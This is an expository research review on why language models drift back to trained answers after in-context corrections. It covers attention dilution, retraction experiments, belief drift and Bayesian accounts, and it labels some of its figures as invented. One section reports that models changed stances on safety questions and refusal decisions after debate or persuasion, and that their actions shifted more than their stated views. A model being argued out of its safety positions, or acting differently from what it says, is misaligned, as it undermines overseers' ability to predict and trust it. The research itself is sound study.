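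A replaced value can also influence a model without becoming its answer. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) used texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control text, the opening sentence said a dinner was on Thursday, so "Thursday" appeared but had never applied to the meeting.

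In eight of nine open models, the log-odds of the overridden value against the correct one were 0.6 to 2.3 nats (units of log-probability) higher than in the control. This means the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were about 1.8 to 10 times higher, though "Monday" could still be the more likely answer.

Ding also blocked attention between parts of the text to find out how the old value reached the answer. In three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew directly on the overridden sentence. In the other six, the pull toward the old value remained when Ding blocked that direct route, and disappeared only when Ding stopped all later text from attending to the sentence. That later text includes the correction, so the vectors computed for the correction can contain information about the old value.

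### Argument and reading

A growing context can also move a model away from its training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them a long task and then asked the same questions again. In some experiments, the model debated another model, or the other model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. In others, the model read material by political authors or did its own research, and nobody tried to persuade it.

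GPT-5 changed sides on 54.7% of moral dilemmas and safety questions after debating them, and on 72.7% when its opponent tried to persuade it with facts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed sides on 24.9% after debate. Reading changed GPT-5's answers less often than debate did. It changed its answer on 13.5% of political questions after reading and on 1.7% after research, while Grok 4 did so on 27.2% after reading and 10.8% after research.

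The models' actions also changed. In tasks where each choice of action implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed after debate in 40.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40.0%. Claude's stated views changed much less, so a tester who only asked for its opinion would have underestimated how much its behaviour had changed.

These results are compatible with reversion because the two kinds of experiment add different material to the context. Filler contains no evidence about the correction, so preservation requires the model to keep the correction. An argument or a book can contain evidence, and a model that never changed its mind after reading would fail the requirement of openness to counter-evidence. Belief drift is a useful name for any shift in a model's beliefs caused by the content of an accumulating context, whether towards its training or away from it.

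But not all of the drift looks like a response to evidence. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in some of the reading material that were most closely related to each survey question. On a subset of conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 90.0% of the time, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. For other texts, the rate rose or fell without a clear pattern. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of the material matters more than specific information about the question. A general slant gives a model little reason to change its view on a particular policy, so some of this drift may be a mistake too.

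Research on models' internals also suggests that they follow whatever line a conversation is taking. Lampinen and colleagues replayed to a model a scripted argument in which one language model says it is conscious and another denies it. As the two sides took turns, the model's internal scores for what is factual swung back and forth. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. This looks more like persona drift, a change in the character a model plays, than weighing evidence.

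Geng and colleagues chose questions that leave room for disagreement. For the safety part, they picked requests that one model accepted and another refused. Arguing a model out of a function name is probably harder than changing its answers to these. They also measured the change right after the task, so they didn't test whether a model would return to its original opinion after a lot of unrelated text.

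In the programmer's session, a colleague might join at turn fifty and insist that `load_frame` still works. If the model then writes `load_frame`, it has given the trained answer, but the colleague may have persuaded it. The programmer can rerun the conversation with neutral messages of the same length in place of the colleague's. If the model now keeps `open_frame`, the colleague's argument caused the switch. She can't distinguish a return to training from drift by the effect of length alone, because drift can also grow with the context. In Geng and colleagues' tests with conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger changes.

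### Conclusions dropped without good reason

Suppose the programmer gave two reasons for the new name, the release notes and a test script that ran without errors. At turn sixty she writes, "Ignore the release notes, they were for a different package." The successful test still supports `open_frame`, so the model should keep using that name. If it becomes unsure of the name or goes back to `load_frame`, it has wrongly treated the name as unsupported because one of the two reasons was withdrawn.

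*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* tested ten open models on problems of this kind. In the simplest, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so the answer is B. When the user withdraws the statement about priority, the answer is still B because of the score. In a paired version of the problem, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

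All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. The second figure rose to 74.5% when the models wrote brief reasoning first. The researchers also told five of the models to review the remaining evidence. This raised their accuracy on these cases by 8.6 points, but the average gain was only 3.2 points when three other tasks were included.

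The models gave up their answers too readily on two logical inference tasks, as they did when choosing a candidate. But on a task that involved keeping track of a changing situation, they were right more often when the answer should stay the same (64.5% of cases) than when it should change (56.4%). So we can't assume that a model will abandon a conclusion whenever someone withdraws a reason for it.

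Dropping a conclusion can look exactly like reverting to training, since a model that gives up `open_frame` may fall back on `load_frame`. The invented velquist library helps tell the two apart. If withdrawing one of two reasons makes the model abandon the velquist name as often as it abandons `open_frame`, the way it handled the withdrawal is enough to explain the failure.

Models can also lose a conclusion when nobody withdraws anything. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark built from two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model sees triples of numbers marked yes or no and lists every candidate rule that fits them, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is above ten". In the other, it lists the circuit faults that would explain a series of instrument readings. A program calculates the right list at every turn. The table gives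 failure rates in per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Failure | What happens | Rules | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | New evidence is redundant, but the model's list becomes wrong | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Failed Update | The user corrects earlier evidence, and the model doesn't reach the right new list | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed Isolation | The model is right without an irrelevant remark and wrong with it | 83.7 | 95.4 |

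The rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues ran each item three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs were independent and all items equally hard, a rate of 47% would correspond to about 19% per run, since 1 − 0.81³ is roughly 0.47. The irrelevant remarks included flattery, time pressure and appeals to authority. The appeals to authority did the most damage, so Failed Isolation is closer to giving in to an argument than to forgetting.

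Failed Stay, in which the model changes its list when new evidence gives it no reason to, is the failure most relevant to a lasting correction. It became more common as the researchers added more redundant evidence. The right list depends on the evidence in each puzzle, so these failures can't be a return to what the model learned in training. Failed Update also became more common when more turns separated the mistaken evidence from its correction.

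Instructions to track the evidence carefully had mixed effects. On the rule puzzles, they raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of Failed Update from 60% to 69%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the right list worked much better. After this training on rule puzzles, the model's rates on new rule puzzles fell to 6.0% for Failed Stay and 8.0% for Failed Update. On the circuit puzzles, which the training hadn't included, its rate of Failed Stay fell to 20.0%.

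### When the trained answer is also a stale value

Suppose the model wrote `load_frame` in a script at turn two, which led the programmer to correct it. From then on, `load_frame` is both the answer from training and an old value in the context. If the model writes it again at turn eighty, the name could come from the weights, the old script or both. Many real corrections have this problem, because people often correct a model only after it has made a mistake. Fu and colleagues avoided it in their experiment on growing contexts by asking for the trained answers separately.

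As a control, the programmer can run the same correction with and without the earlier wrong answer. In one copy of the conversation, the script at turn two calls `load_frame`. In the other, she asks for a script that doesn't load a table, and the model writes one of about the same length. Everything from the correction onwards should be identical in both copies, including the model's replies, which she can paste in rather than generate again.

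If `load_frame` reappears equally often in both copies, the earlier script isn't needed to explain the error. If it reappears only when the script is there, the model is probably reusing a stale value. She can also run both versions with the velquist library, where `load_frame` is an arbitrary wrong name the model gave before the correction. The following invented figures show the percentage of answers that use `load_frame` after 100,000 tokens of filler.

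| | No earlier wrong answer | Earlier wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real library | 12 | 30 |
| Velquist | 1 | 9 |

In the top row, `load_frame` returns in 12% of runs even though it never appeared in the conversation. Nearly all of this probably comes from training, since the figure for velquist is only 1%. The earlier script adds 18 points for the real library and 8 for velquist, so a stale value can cause the error even when training doesn't contribute. The two effects may not simply add up, so she needs all four conditions to see how they combine.

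The correction itself can spoil this comparison, because "`load_frame` is now called `open_frame`" puts the old name into every copy. Guo and colleagues found that mentioning an old value can make a model return to it, even when the mention is clearly outdated. She should instead write "the function that loads a table is now called `open_frame`" and keep `load_frame` out of the filler too.

She may also want to know whether the old name causes mistakes only when it belongs to this function, or wherever it appears. Based on Ding's control, she could add a third version in which the script at turn two calls `load_frame` from another library. The name then appears as often as before, but never as an answer to the same question. If the model makes just as many mistakes in this version, exposure to the name alone may explain the effect of the earlier script.

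Running the conversation without the model's earlier answer would be a more reliable control than blocking attention to that answer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* tried blocking on cases where the answer should stay the same. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on the task about priority and fell by 9.0 points on the one about a changing situation. But the researchers blocked attention only from the last token of the input, and Ding found that an old value can reach the answer through the text in between. Leaving out the earlier answer prevents this, and it also works with commercial models whose attention the programmer can't access.

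## How attention to a correction weakens with length

When `load_frame` comes back even though nothing in the conversation supports it, the added text must have weakened the correction in some other way. One possible cause is softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Each new token therefore takes a little weight from the earlier ones, even if it is only part of a thank-you message.

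### A shrinking share

A head computes a score for each token so far, and softmax gives the token a weight in proportion to e^score. Suppose the programmer's correction takes up k of the n tokens in the context. Suppose also that all the filler has the same score and each token of the correction scores Δ higher. The filler's score then cancels out, and the correction's attention share, its fraction of the head's total weight, is

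share = k·e^Δ / (k·e^Δ + n − k)

With k = 20 and Δ = 6, each correction token gets about 400 times the weight of a filler token, but the correction's total share of attention still falls sharply as the context grows.

| Tokens in the context | Attention share of the correction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 |

Solving the formula for the margin shows what would prevent this:

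Δ = log(share / (1 − share)) + log((n − k) / k)

If the share stays constant, the first term is fixed, so Δ must grow with log n, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. To keep a share of 0.89 at 100,000 tokens, the correction would need a margin of 10.6 instead of 6.

The formula depends on the length of the context but not on the correction's distance from the end, so filler before the correction dilutes attention to it as much as filler after it. If dilution were the only cause of reversion, the programmer would see the model revert just as often when she put the filler before the correction as when she put it after.

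### The theorem and its limits

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must disperse in a long enough text if the scores stay between two fixed limits. Call the distance between those limits the spread, δ. Let θ be the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax exponentiates them and is normally 1. The weight w of any one of n tokens then satisfies

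e^(−δ/θ) / n ≤ w ≤ e^(δ/θ) / n

Both limits on a token's weight fall in proportion to 1/n, so the weight does too. This result assumes that attention scores are bounded, and the researchers showed that a standard transformer meets this assumption. Its vocabulary is finite, its feed-forward layers are continuous functions, and attention only takes averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The scores computed from them are therefore bounded too.

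The length at which the theorem guarantees this depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open model, and found an average spread of 5.7 across its heads. With that spread, a correction of 20 tokens can receive at most 6% of a head's attention in a context of 100,000 tokens. But the largest spread was 14.8. For that head, the upper limit on a single token's weight stays above 1 until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out the head keeping nearly all its attention on the correction for a whole session.

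A low share also doesn't settle how much influence the correction has, since later tokens can pick up information from it and pass it on. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, took this relay into account. Suppose two prompts of at most P tokens precede the same text. In a model with L layers, the final vectors t tokens later differ by at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

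where C depends on the weights. Relay contributes only the logarithm, so the difference must eventually vanish. In trained models, however, C is so large that the bound is uninformative at every length Xiang tested.

Xiang therefore also measured the difference directly in trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, over as many as 2,048 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the difference fell roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7). An exponent of −0.6 means about a quarter of the difference remains when the text is ten times as long. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect of changing one word faded as fast as the effect of replacing the whole sentence. A more emphatic correction might therefore have a stronger effect at first but fade just as fast.

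### Why the trained answer might gain

Dilution would explain why a correction gets weaker, but not why the trained answer replaces it. The trained answer may return because the model recalls it from the words of the question, which are always close to the answer in the text. When the programmer asks for another import routine, her latest message contains the library's name, while the correction is eighty turns back.

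*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how four open models combine a cue in the text with what they learned in training. For example, the year in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" determines whether the answer is Real Madrid or Juventus. The researchers blocked attention to the year from one part of the sentence at a time. Blocking it from the player's name made the answers worse in the early and middle layers, and blocking it from the last word made them worse from the middle layers onwards. So the year influenced the answer by two routes, both starting with attention to the year.

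If a correction works similarly, both routes have to carry information across the filler, while the name that triggers the trained answer stays nearby. This is an extrapolation, because the year in these prompts was only a few tokens away and determined which of the facts the model already knew it should give.

The asymmetry is also only partial, because the final position has to attend to the name in the question to extract the trained fact, and the filler competes for that attention too. By the formula, a two-token name would lose its share of attention faster than a 20-token correction with the same margin. The trained answer has an advantage only if the name keeps a larger margin, perhaps because some heads favour nearby text, or if much of the recall happens in feed-forward layers, which don't attend to other tokens. Neither Niwa and colleagues nor Xiang compared the name's share with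 the correction's as the context grew.

A model can also give its trained answer by attending to a copy of that answer in the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* gave GPT-2 XL one passage that supported its trained answer and another that contradicted it. The model chose the trained answer 97.6% of the time, but the study found that the model copied it from the supporting passage instead of recalling it from the name in the question. If an old script with `load_frame` is still in the programmer's session, more filler will weaken attention to that script as well as to the correction.

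An attention head that promotes the context's answer in one prompt can promote the trained answer in another, so watching the context heads is not a reliable way to follow a correction. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Some heads stood out as the strongest promoters of the context's answer when the conflict was a single swapped word. When a coherent passage supported the new answer, half of those heads promoted the trained answer instead. A head's effect depended on what earlier layers had written into the residual stream. Filler after the correction could also change what those layers write, so a head that supports the correction at turn three may not support it at turn eighty.

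### Volume and competition

The formula's least realistic assumption is that all the other text scores the same. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the margins in Llama-3.1-8B, using the heads that attended most to a passage containing the answer. That passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than a repeated sentence about grass and sky, but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic without the answer.

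These differences matter a great deal because softmax exponentiates them. Take a correction of 20 tokens in a context of 100,000, with a margin of 10 over the filler. Its share is 0.82, so a sharp head can withstand a lot of neutral text. Now replace 1,000 tokens of filler with related text that scores only 2.5 below the correction:

share = 20 / (20 + 98,980·e^(−10) + 1,000·e^(−2.5)) ≈ 20 / (20 + 4.5 + 82.1) ≈ 0.19

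One per cent of the context now receives far more attention than all the filler. In the programmer's session, a page of documentation about other loading functions could draw more attention away from the correction than a hundred pages of small talk.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues kept the context at 128K tokens and replaced more and more of the filler with related passages. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first tenth of these replacements caused 58% of the total loss of accuracy. If every related passage had lowered accuracy equally, that share would have been 10%.

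In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (November 2026) found that neutral text alone could do almost no harm to a model's recall. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at lengths up to 32K tokens. When the filler was other statements of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

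The second result is weaker evidence than it seems because, at those lengths, the added statements always included other codes for the same key, and nothing marked which code was correct. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Some contexts of up to 2,048 tokens had no such contradiction, and in those all five models were at least 97% accurate, so similar wording did little harm by itself.

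Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability lost stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A correction could therefore lose attention for a long time without visible effect and then fail quite suddenly. But Liu didn't change the attention to test whether the answers would change with it, and the codes were invented, so the models had learned no competing answer in training.

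Attention share doesn't explain everything either. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by deleting either related passages or random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way. If the random passages scored anywhere near as low as the repeated filler, the formula predicts that deleting them would hardly have helped.

### A million tokens

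In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to read a collection of documents and name the one that answered a query. On a set of web search questions, it was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens).

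In the layer where the model's answer settled, the right document contributed 91% of the attention output with 500 documents and 1% with 10,000. The output's overall size fell by only about a third, so the layer still added a lot to the residual stream, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the right document the highest score for 33% of the queries, although the model named it for only 18.8%.

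Part of the decline occurs because a larger collection contains more documents that nearly fit. A conventional search model, which encodes each document separately and so has no shared softmax to dilute, still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. These documents were also much easier to confuse with the right one than the thanks and debugging in an ordinary session are with a correction. The language model had trained with only 256 documents at a time, but that doesn't fully explain its decline, because Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model built for long contexts, also fell, from 95.0% to 16.2%.

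### Sharper attention

Lowering the temperature enlarges the margins. A temperature of 0.9 turns a margin of 6 into 6.7, which in the formula nearly doubles the correction's share at 100,000 tokens, from 0.07 to 0.14. But when Gao and colleagues lowered the temperature in Llama-3.1-8B in May 2026, accuracy got worse whatever the proportion of related passages. They think this is because the rest of the network had learned to work with a temperature of 1.

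Sharpening also helps only if the right token already has the highest score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that the highest score among distractors rises as their number grows, even if none of them is a particularly good match. A head at a low temperature can then put most of its attention on the wrong token. Heads also depend on one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that lowering the temperature of a single head in a small transformer often made the whole model perform worse.

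It works better to train a model with a softmax that takes length into account. A method called SSMax multiplies the scores by s·log N, where s is a tunable number and N is the number of competing items. If the right item has a margin of Δ over all the others, its advantage becomes e^(s·Δ·log N) = N^(sΔ), and its share is

N^(sΔ) / (N^(sΔ) + N − 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

When sΔ is greater than 1, the share no longer shrinks as N grows. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model this way, and its accuracy on the web search questions with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the layer they studied, up from 0.18%, so a model can sometimes use information that receives very little of its attention.

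Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the best factor to multiply attention scores by depends on how many tokens score close to the top one. The factor is log n if all the competitors trail the top score by the same fixed margin, as in the formula above. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than those in its training, its predictions were best with a factor between (log n)² and (log n)^2.5. A small model that learned its own factor learned about the square root of log n. Qwen-7B-Chat has a length-dependent factor by default, and so do models that use the YaRN method for extending the context window. For these models, a calculation with a constant Δ will probably overstate the dilution.

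Sparse attention removes some of the documents competing for attention. In another version of their model, Gollapudi and colleagues ranked the documents by their attention scores partway through the network and passed only the top 256 to the later layers. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy to 18.8% on the web search questions and from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA questions. The conventional search model scored 20.2% and 79.5% on the same two sets.

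*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with entmax, a function that gives exactly zero weight to any token whose score is below a threshold. Filler below the threshold then takes no attention from other tokens, so the dispersion theorem doesn't apply. A model trained on sequences of 64 tokens was still 95.3% accurate on a synthetic lookup task at 65,000 tokens. The risk is that a correction could also score below the threshold and get no attention. As with SSMax, a developer has to build entmax into the model, and the programmer can't switch it on during a session.

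### From dilution to reversion

Each step of the argument has some support, but of very different kinds.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| With bounded scores, each token's share falls as 1/n | Proved, but possibly only relevant at extreme lengths |
| The share falls in trained models at practical lengths | Measured, mostly with similar documents or rival statements as the added text |
| Answers get worse as the share falls | Measured as a correlation, with invented facts |
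| Added attention restores the influence of earlier text | Shown by intervention in small models |
| The trained answer takes over from a diluted correction | Inferred |

Guo and colleagues found that redirecting attention to a current value corrected most errors in which the model gave an old value, which supports the fourth step. Xiang addressed dilution more directly by adding log((q + 1)/P) to the attention scores of a P-token prompt at each later position q. This is just enough to cancel the dilution if attention is otherwise uniform.

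Boosting attention to the prompt lowered the decay exponent in the last layer of a trained Pythia-160M from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of later text lowered it only to 0.53, so most of the effect came from attention to the prompt. Boosting the prompt also made the model's predictions of ordinary text noticeably worse. With a boost half as strong, a small Qwen model followed an instruction to answer in French in 94% of its replies, up from 31%, though this tested an instruction rather than a corrected fact.

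The closest behavioural test of the last step doesn't fit the dilution argument well. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between a false claim, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and the question. In one Ministral model, the share of cases in which the false answer beat the trained one fell by 38.8 percentage points, which they describe as dilution of the claim. But with only 128 tokens of filler, a seven-token claim with a margin of 6 would still have 96% of a head's attention. Either the margin was much smaller or the filler weakened the claim's effect in some other way.

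In Pythia-2.8B, the same filler had the opposite effect, raising the rate at which the model followed the claim from 29% to 93%. When the researchers moved the filler in front of the claim, which kept the total length the same, the model followed the claim 41% of the time. The formula predicts no difference between the two arrangements.

No published experiment appears to have followed a corrected fact through all the steps. This would need an open model, because researchers would have to change its attention. They could repeat the programmer's test on corrected facts, with up to 100,000 tokens of neutral filler, and record each correction's attention share and the model's answer. At the longest length, they would then raise the scores of the correction's tokens until its share returned to its original level. In the example with 20 tokens and a margin of 6, this would take an increase of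 4.6. As a control, they would raise the scores of an equally long stretch of filler by the same amount.

If dilution causes reversion, the first change should make the model write `open_frame` again, and the second shouldn't. Conversely, lowering the correction's attention scores in a short conversation until its share of attention matches the one at 100,000 tokens should make the model write `load_frame`, even without filler.

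## Weighing a correction against the training prior

Dilution would leave the programmer's correction with less influence. Whether the model then writes `load_frame` also depends on how strongly its training favours that name. Bayes' rule puts the two on the same scale. It uses odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by the probability of its rival:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

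The prior odds describe the belief before the correction. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the programmer's remark would be if the function had been renamed than if it hadn't. Its logarithm is the weight of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures this weight in language models as the change in log odds after each new piece of evidence.

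Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against `open_frame` and the programmer's remark has a Bayes factor of 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, the posterior odds are −3 + 4 = 1, which is 10 to 1 in favour of `open_frame`. The model therefore gives the correction a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

Unrelated messages don't change an ideal reasoner's belief that the function has a new name. A request to tidy the comments is equally likely whether or not the name is new, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the logarithm of that factor is 0. Even eighty such messages leave the log odds unchanged, which is the probabilistic counterpart of preservation. In a real session the belief should even rise, because each script that calls `open_frame` without crashing is further evidence for the new name.

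### A correction that loses weight

Bayes' rule therefore can't explain reversion without a further assumption, which is that the correction's weight shrinks as text accumulates while the prior keeps its full strength. If a fraction *f* of the weight remains, then

log odds = −3 + 4f

With half the weight left, the log odds are −1, or 10 to 1 against the correction, and belief in it drops to about 9%. The two names are equally likely when f = 3/4, so losing just over a quarter of the weight is enough to make `load_frame` the more likely name again. Halving the weight has a large effect because it cuts the Bayes factor from 10,000 to 100. Halving the factor itself, to 5,000, would leave belief at 83%.

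The next table compares three facts. The model accepts all three corrections at 91%, but its priors against them differ, and so do the Bayes factors needed to overcome those priors.

| Weight remaining | Prior 1,000 to 1 against, factor 10,000 | Prior 10 to 1 against, factor 100 | Even prior, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 75% | 50% | 76% | 85% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 76% |
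| 25% | 1% | 24% | 64% |

The model switches back when *f*, the fraction of the correction's weight that remains, falls to the log of the prior odds against the correction divided by the log of its Bayes factor. Overcoming a strong prior takes a heavy correction, and a proportional loss removes more weight from a heavy correction than from a light one. The most strongly held priors therefore return first, although a test straight after the correction would find no difference between the three facts. With an even prior, as for the invented velquist library, belief in the correction weakens towards 50% but the model never switches.

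Jeripity Venkata found that well-known facts were harder to displace once a model had stated its own answer. If models weigh a correction against their training prior, these facts should also be among the first to return after a correction, but no experiment appears to have tested that.

### Forgetting without reverting

Some studies have found that models give less weight to older evidence, which appears to support the discount assumption. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small open models 100 flips of a coin that favoured heads in the first half and tails in the second. They described the models' predicted probability of heads as H/(H + T), where H and T were running counts of heads and tails. They multiplied both counts by a factor *d* before adding each new flip.

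A factor of 1 would mean that old flips count as much as new ones. The best fit for the eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.88, so a flip from ten steps back counted for about 28% as much as the latest one. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found factors below 1 in tests with dice and with a shifting average.

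Forgetting was sensible in these tests because the coin changed halfway through, and anyone who suspects that a coin may change should rely more on recent flips. The older flips also lost weight only as new flips arrived. But when a programmer mentions a renamed function and then makes small talk, the name hasn't changed again, and the small talk contains no new evidence about it.

Forgetting everything equally wouldn't return the model to what it learned in training, either. If filler shrank both counts by the same factor without adding a flip, H/(H + T) wouldn't change. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which moves the belief towards even odds by raising it to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, odds of 10 to 1 become about 3 to 1, and repeating the step never takes them below 1 to 1. The model would become less sure of `open_frame`, or easier to persuade otherwise,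 but it wouldn't come to prefer `load_frame` unless the correction lost influence while the prior didn't. This is at least plausible for a language model, since the prior is in the weights and the correction is in the context.

Older evidence can count for as much as newer evidence, or more. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a formula in which one parameter sets whether older evidence gets less weight than newer evidence, the same weight or more. Igoe and colleagues found a slight bias towards earlier evidence in an open Qwen model.

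These studies give little support to the idea that a falling attention share contributes to the discount. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention on a block of flips and the accuracy of the model's estimate. Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation in Llama-3.1-8B, but elsewhere in the paper they describe attention and accuracy as decoupled.

### How belief grows with examples

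Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of Bayes' rule to models that read many examples of an unusual behaviour. Their study first appeared in November 2025. After *N* examples,

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

belief = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Here *b* is the log prior odds, in natural logarithms, γ is the strength of the examples, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly further examples lose value. The formula assumes that the *n*th example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), and adding these up gives a total that grows as N^(1−α). Belief follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It passes 50% when the log odds are zero, which happens at

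N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If b = −6 (odds of about 400 to 1 against the behaviour), γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the threshold is (6/2)² = 9 examples. If γ is 1 instead, the threshold is 6² = 36. Halving the strength of the examples quadruples the number needed, because later examples add so little. With γ = 2, the first adds 2 to the log odds and the ninth adds only 0.34.

If the programmer's session contains 16 scripts that use `open_frame` and γ = 2, the log odds are −6 + 2 × 4 = 2, and belief in the new name is 88%. If filler reduced γ to 1, the log odds would fall to −2 and belief to 12%. Belief changes fastest around γ = 1.5, where the log odds are zero, so here too a gradual decline in γ could cause a sudden drop in belief.

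The experiments don't show that filler reduces γ. Bigelow and colleagues gave four open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, between 0 and 128 examples. Most examples were yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say something, answered as a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist would. In another task, they swapped the meanings of the sentiment labels for financial news. The researchers also changed the prior odds directly through activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state.

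The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B on the persona questions. It fits averages over 100 sampled contexts, so it may describe any one conversation less well. α measures how little each further example adds. It doesn't measure how quickly an earlier example loses influence, because the researchers never held the number of examples fixed while adding unrelated text.

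A single statement may also affect a model differently from a series of examples. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a coin as either a record of flips or a stated rate of heads. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next flip followed a 64-flip record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, but followed a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. When asked for an estimate instead, the model relied on the stated rate and not on the record. The larger models made better use of both. Telling a small model the new name might therefore change its answers to questions more than the code it writes, much as stating the year changed the models' answers but not their verbs.

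### Are language models Bayesian at all?

The calculations so far treat a model as a Bayesian reasoner with one defect, and researchers disagree about whether that description is fair. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian reasoner's current belief to equal the average of what it expects to believe later. A reasoner that expects its confidence to fall should lower it now. The models met this requirement over short sequences but drifted over longer ones. A model that predictably returned to its training after neutral text would fail in the same way.

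Later work found closer agreement with Bayes' rule, mostly in controlled tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on tasks such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn came to behave like Bayesian predictors. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in such a task, but that no theorem extends this to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

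In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open models long strings of letters generated by random processes that move between hidden states. After each letter, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each hidden state, and together these probabilities form a belief about the process. Linear probes recovered the probabilities from the models' activations, explaining 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer. Replacing this information with that of an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using it. But the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, and every letter provided fresh evidence, so the study did not test whether a belief would last without new evidence.

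Copying could produce some of the same behaviour. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B word sequences generated by walks on two hidden networks. Some of the model's predictions could come from attention heads that copy what followed the same word earlier. However, transplanting internal vectors from a walk on one network into a walk on the other also made the model more likely to predict steps that had never appeared in the second walk. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies at the same time.

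The case against the Bayesian view is mostly about how far models shift their beliefs. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 100 coin flips, one per turn. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, but small models often moved too little and large ones too far. Igoe and colleagues asked two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge biological hypotheses as experimental findings came in. Both also overreacted, changing their log odds by more than the findings justified.

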